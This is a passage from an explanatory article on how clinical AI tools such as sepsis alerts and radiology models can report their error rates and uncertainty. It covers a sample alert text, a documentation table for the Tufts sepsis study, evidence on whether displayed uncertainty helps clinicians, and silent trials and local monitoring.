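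The no-AI cases always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap, and nobody examined a real patient. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which estimates to withhold. A real tool wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would withhold some helpful estimates and show some harmful ones. The result may also not apply to the Utrecht arrangement, where a radiologist would receive an exam without any AI output.

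A tool can make its abstentions more helpful by asking for the information it lacks. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a language model answer, request more information about the patient, or pass the case to a clinician. A doctor can act on a request for a missing blood test, unlike a bare deferral.

A tool could also decide which predictions to withhold by how harmful a mistake would be. Withholding the predictions closest to 50% treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad. In Bench's simplified model of screening for atrial fibrillation, flagging a person becomes worthwhile at a probability of 38% if a missed case carries a 2.5% yearly risk of stroke, and at 22% if the stroke risk is 5.5%. Withholding the predictions with the highest expected harm generally worked better when one kind of error was much worse than the other. The calculation assumes that people whose predictions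 the tool withholds can repeat the measurement almost for free, and ignores anything else that happens to them.

The reverse arrangement lets the AI decide when the person is unsure. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues tested several ways of combining an AI with four junior radiologists in Iran (*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, 2026). Using the more suspicious of the two opinions in uncertain cases raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.88. The test set excluded every exam that experts had first classed as "probably benign", which probably removed many of the most ambiguous cases.

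### A sepsis alert that shows its error rates

The study by Tuttle and colleagues at Tufts contains enough information for a more useful alert than clinicians usually get. A hypothetical version for the hospitals in the study could read:

> This patient has triggered a sepsis alert with a score of 31 (alerts start at 25). The score is not a percentage. Sepsis followed in about 14 of every 100 stays with an alert, compared with about 3 in 100 stays overall. The tool misses about 4 in 10 sepsis cases, so a patient without an alert can still have sepsis. Correct alerts typically come about 2 hours before sepsis. These figures come from a test on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston from 16 August to 31 October 2024. Staff did not see the alerts during the test.

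The usual summary of the same results is "AUC 0.86", which describes only how well the scores rank patients. A nurse could easily take it to mean that the flagged patient has an 86% chance of sepsis, which is about six times the real figure. The AUC also does not show that the tool misses four cases in ten.

The comparison with 3 in 100 matters because 14 in 100 sounds poor on its own. An alert means sepsis is more than four times as likely as in an average stay, which justifies a two-minute check.

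The 14 in 100 applies only if the alert appears once per stay. If it reappeared every time the score stayed high, the right figure to show would be the prediction-level one, about 4 in 100 within eight hours. The alert also shows the same 14 in 100 for a score of 26 and a score of 90. A hospital with enough local cases could instead show how often sepsis followed scores in the same range as the patient's.

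The 14.5% PPV has a margin of error of only about one percentage point either way, because the test included about 4,480 stays with an alert. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, however, the PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, even though each had tuned the model on its own patients. Printing "14.5%, plus or minus 1" on an alert in another city would account for chance but leave out the larger variation between sites. The place and dates of the test are therefore more useful to a clinician than a narrow margin of error.

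### What the documentation should add

An alert has room for only a few lines, so the tool's documentation should hold the details that the people who buy, configure and monitor it need, whether or not the law requires them. The table shows what that documentation could contain for the Tufts hospitals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All emergency and inpatient stays, average age 52, 3.3% with sepsis. The test left out 119 stays in which sepsis had begun by the time of the first score. |
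| Task | Warn of sepsis before it begins, with a new score every 15 minutes. The accuracy figures use the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay for everyone else. |
| Reference label | Sepsis-3, counted when staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's quick SOFA score had risen by two points or more. |
| Threshold | 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sensitivity 62%, specificity 87.6%. |
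| Last local check | August to October 2024, on Epic's untuned "global" version. |
| Known blind spots | Among patients under 34, the tool missed 65% of cases, though there were only 54. Among those over 69, the AUC was 0.75. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours made the results much worse. |

A name is not enough in the entry for the reference label, because two hospitals could both report accuracy "for Sepsis-3" and be counting different patients. Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3, but they measured organ failure with the full SOFA scale, which relies partly on laboratory results. Tuttle and colleagues describe using the quick version, which uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

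Research papers seldom supply the information a tool would need to state its uncertainty. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched leading medical informatics journals for machine-learning articles from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% reported external validation and 0.3% dealt with measuring or managing uncertainty. The search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed papers that gave a margin of error without mentioning it there. The true shares are probably higher, though still low.

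### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

There is little direct evidence that clinicians decide better when a tool displays its uncertainty. In one experiment described earlier, physicians using ChestAId saw randomly chosen confidence figures. In another, radiologists reading Stanford X-rays saw real probabilities but became no more accurate on average.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a more favourable result. Nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around infected areas on spine scans, with and without a display of the AI's uncertainty. With the display, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Those results don't show that the physicians judged the outlines more accurately, and more trust is an improvement only if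 it is limited to the good outlines.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave student and qualified radiographers AI feedback on bone X-rays, first heat maps and then a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when a confidence figure should help most. It also didn't help the students on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Participants trusted the AI less as the study went on.

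The sceptics' objection that staff will ignore the extra text doesn't justify leaving error rates out of an alert, since staff who never read them are no worse off. The evidence on alert fatigue does suggest that a nurse who sees the same three sentences on every alert will soon stop reading them. That is a good reason to keep the alert short and to teach staff the error rates before the tool goes live.

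Others worry about delay, particularly in sepsis, where treatment is urgent. The spine study suggests the opposite, but physicians checking outlines at a desk work in different conditions from a nurse on a busy ward. Reading two lines takes seconds. A wide range would cause a longer delay if it led a doctor to wait for another test, although for some patients waiting would be the right decision.

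A more serious concern is that candour could lower trust in good tools. The clinical officers in Nairobi already followed sound advice in full less than a fifth of the time, and people seem to give an AI less weight when they believe it is less accurate. Staff told that 86 of every 100 alerts are false might dismiss all of them. But staff find out about false alerts anyway. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes trust collapsing after users saw errors, even when the tool was performing as well as expected. Clinicians who know to expect six false alerts for each true one have less reason to lose trust after seeing three false ones. No experiment described here tested this directly.

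A theoretical objection to showing a range around a patient's risk is that the range shouldn't change the decision. A man who would choose a biopsy at any cancer risk above 5% should go by the best single estimate. Riley and colleagues reply that ignoring uncertainty can distort the estimate itself. In their example, the ordinary model formula gave a man a risk of 5.1%, above his 5% threshold, but the average across the bootstrap models was 4.7%. They add that a wide range can be a reason to gather more information before deciding. A man of 85 with several illnesses might accept a 0.5% risk with a range of 0.1% to 10%, while a healthy man of 40 might want another test.

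They don't recommend showing the range to every patient, because a single percentage is already hard to explain and uncertainty can cause anxiety. Patient groups, however, said they generally wanted to know. One person whose relative had been given a 70% chance of survival wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought that knowing might have changed the treatment. The same person acknowledged that some families would rather not be told, especially if there is only one treatment.

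*Patient-Centred Communication About AI-Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial with surgical patients, suggests that openness need not damage trust. Patients who had a structured conversation about AI information and its limits felt less uncertain about that information, and trusted their clinical team more, than patients who had a general supportive conversation. The difference in uncertainty was about 2.5 standard deviations, large enough that the questionnaire may mainly have measured whether patients remembered the conversation. The trial tested a conversation with a professional, so the result may not apply to a line of text on a screen.

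### Silent trials and local monitoring

These statements are of little use without local figures, which a hospital can collect in a silent trial. The tool runs on current patients, but nobody who treats them sees its output. *AI as an intervention* describes the purpose as measuring how a model behaves under real conditions without affecting care. The Tufts study was a silent trial, so its alerts couldn't prompt clinicians to place the orders used to define sepsis.

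Hospitals have used silent trials for other tools too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS trust ran a chest X-ray AI in "shadow mode" and used the results to configure the tool and prepare its safety documents. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, silently predicted the length of stay for 1,052 heart patients over the first six months of 2024 and checked the results monthly. Monthly figures can show a gradual decline that one overall figure would hide.

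A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the tool or whether patients will benefit. If the tool works, withholding its alerts is also an ethical problem. At Tufts, 650 correct sepsis alerts reached nobody. Many would have made no difference, since half came two hours or less before sepsis and doctors may already have suspected it, but some might have helped. The trial should therefore run only until it has counted enough cases. A week or two would have been enough to check calibration at Tufts, but estimates for young patients or a rare condition take much longer.

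*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that silent trials have no formal guidance and that researchers don't even agree on what to call them. It also found little evidence on how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models once they are in use.

Monitoring is harder after launch because staff can see the alerts. The number of alerts per day is easy to track, and a sudden jump can reveal a software upgrade like the one in Aberdeen. Measuring the PPV takes more work because somebody has to check what happened to flagged patients. Finding missed cases takes the most work. At Tufts, only about 1.5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,400 of those charts to find 50 missed cases. Searching the records for the Sepsis-3 criteria is much quicker, but it finds only the patients whom clinicians suspected and treated.

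A change in the tool or the hospital should trigger a new check before the next scheduled one. New scanners, retrained models and different rules for muting alerts can make the printed figures wrong. If the model has changed since the date on the alert, October 2024, the "14 in 100" applies to a version that the hospital no longer uses.
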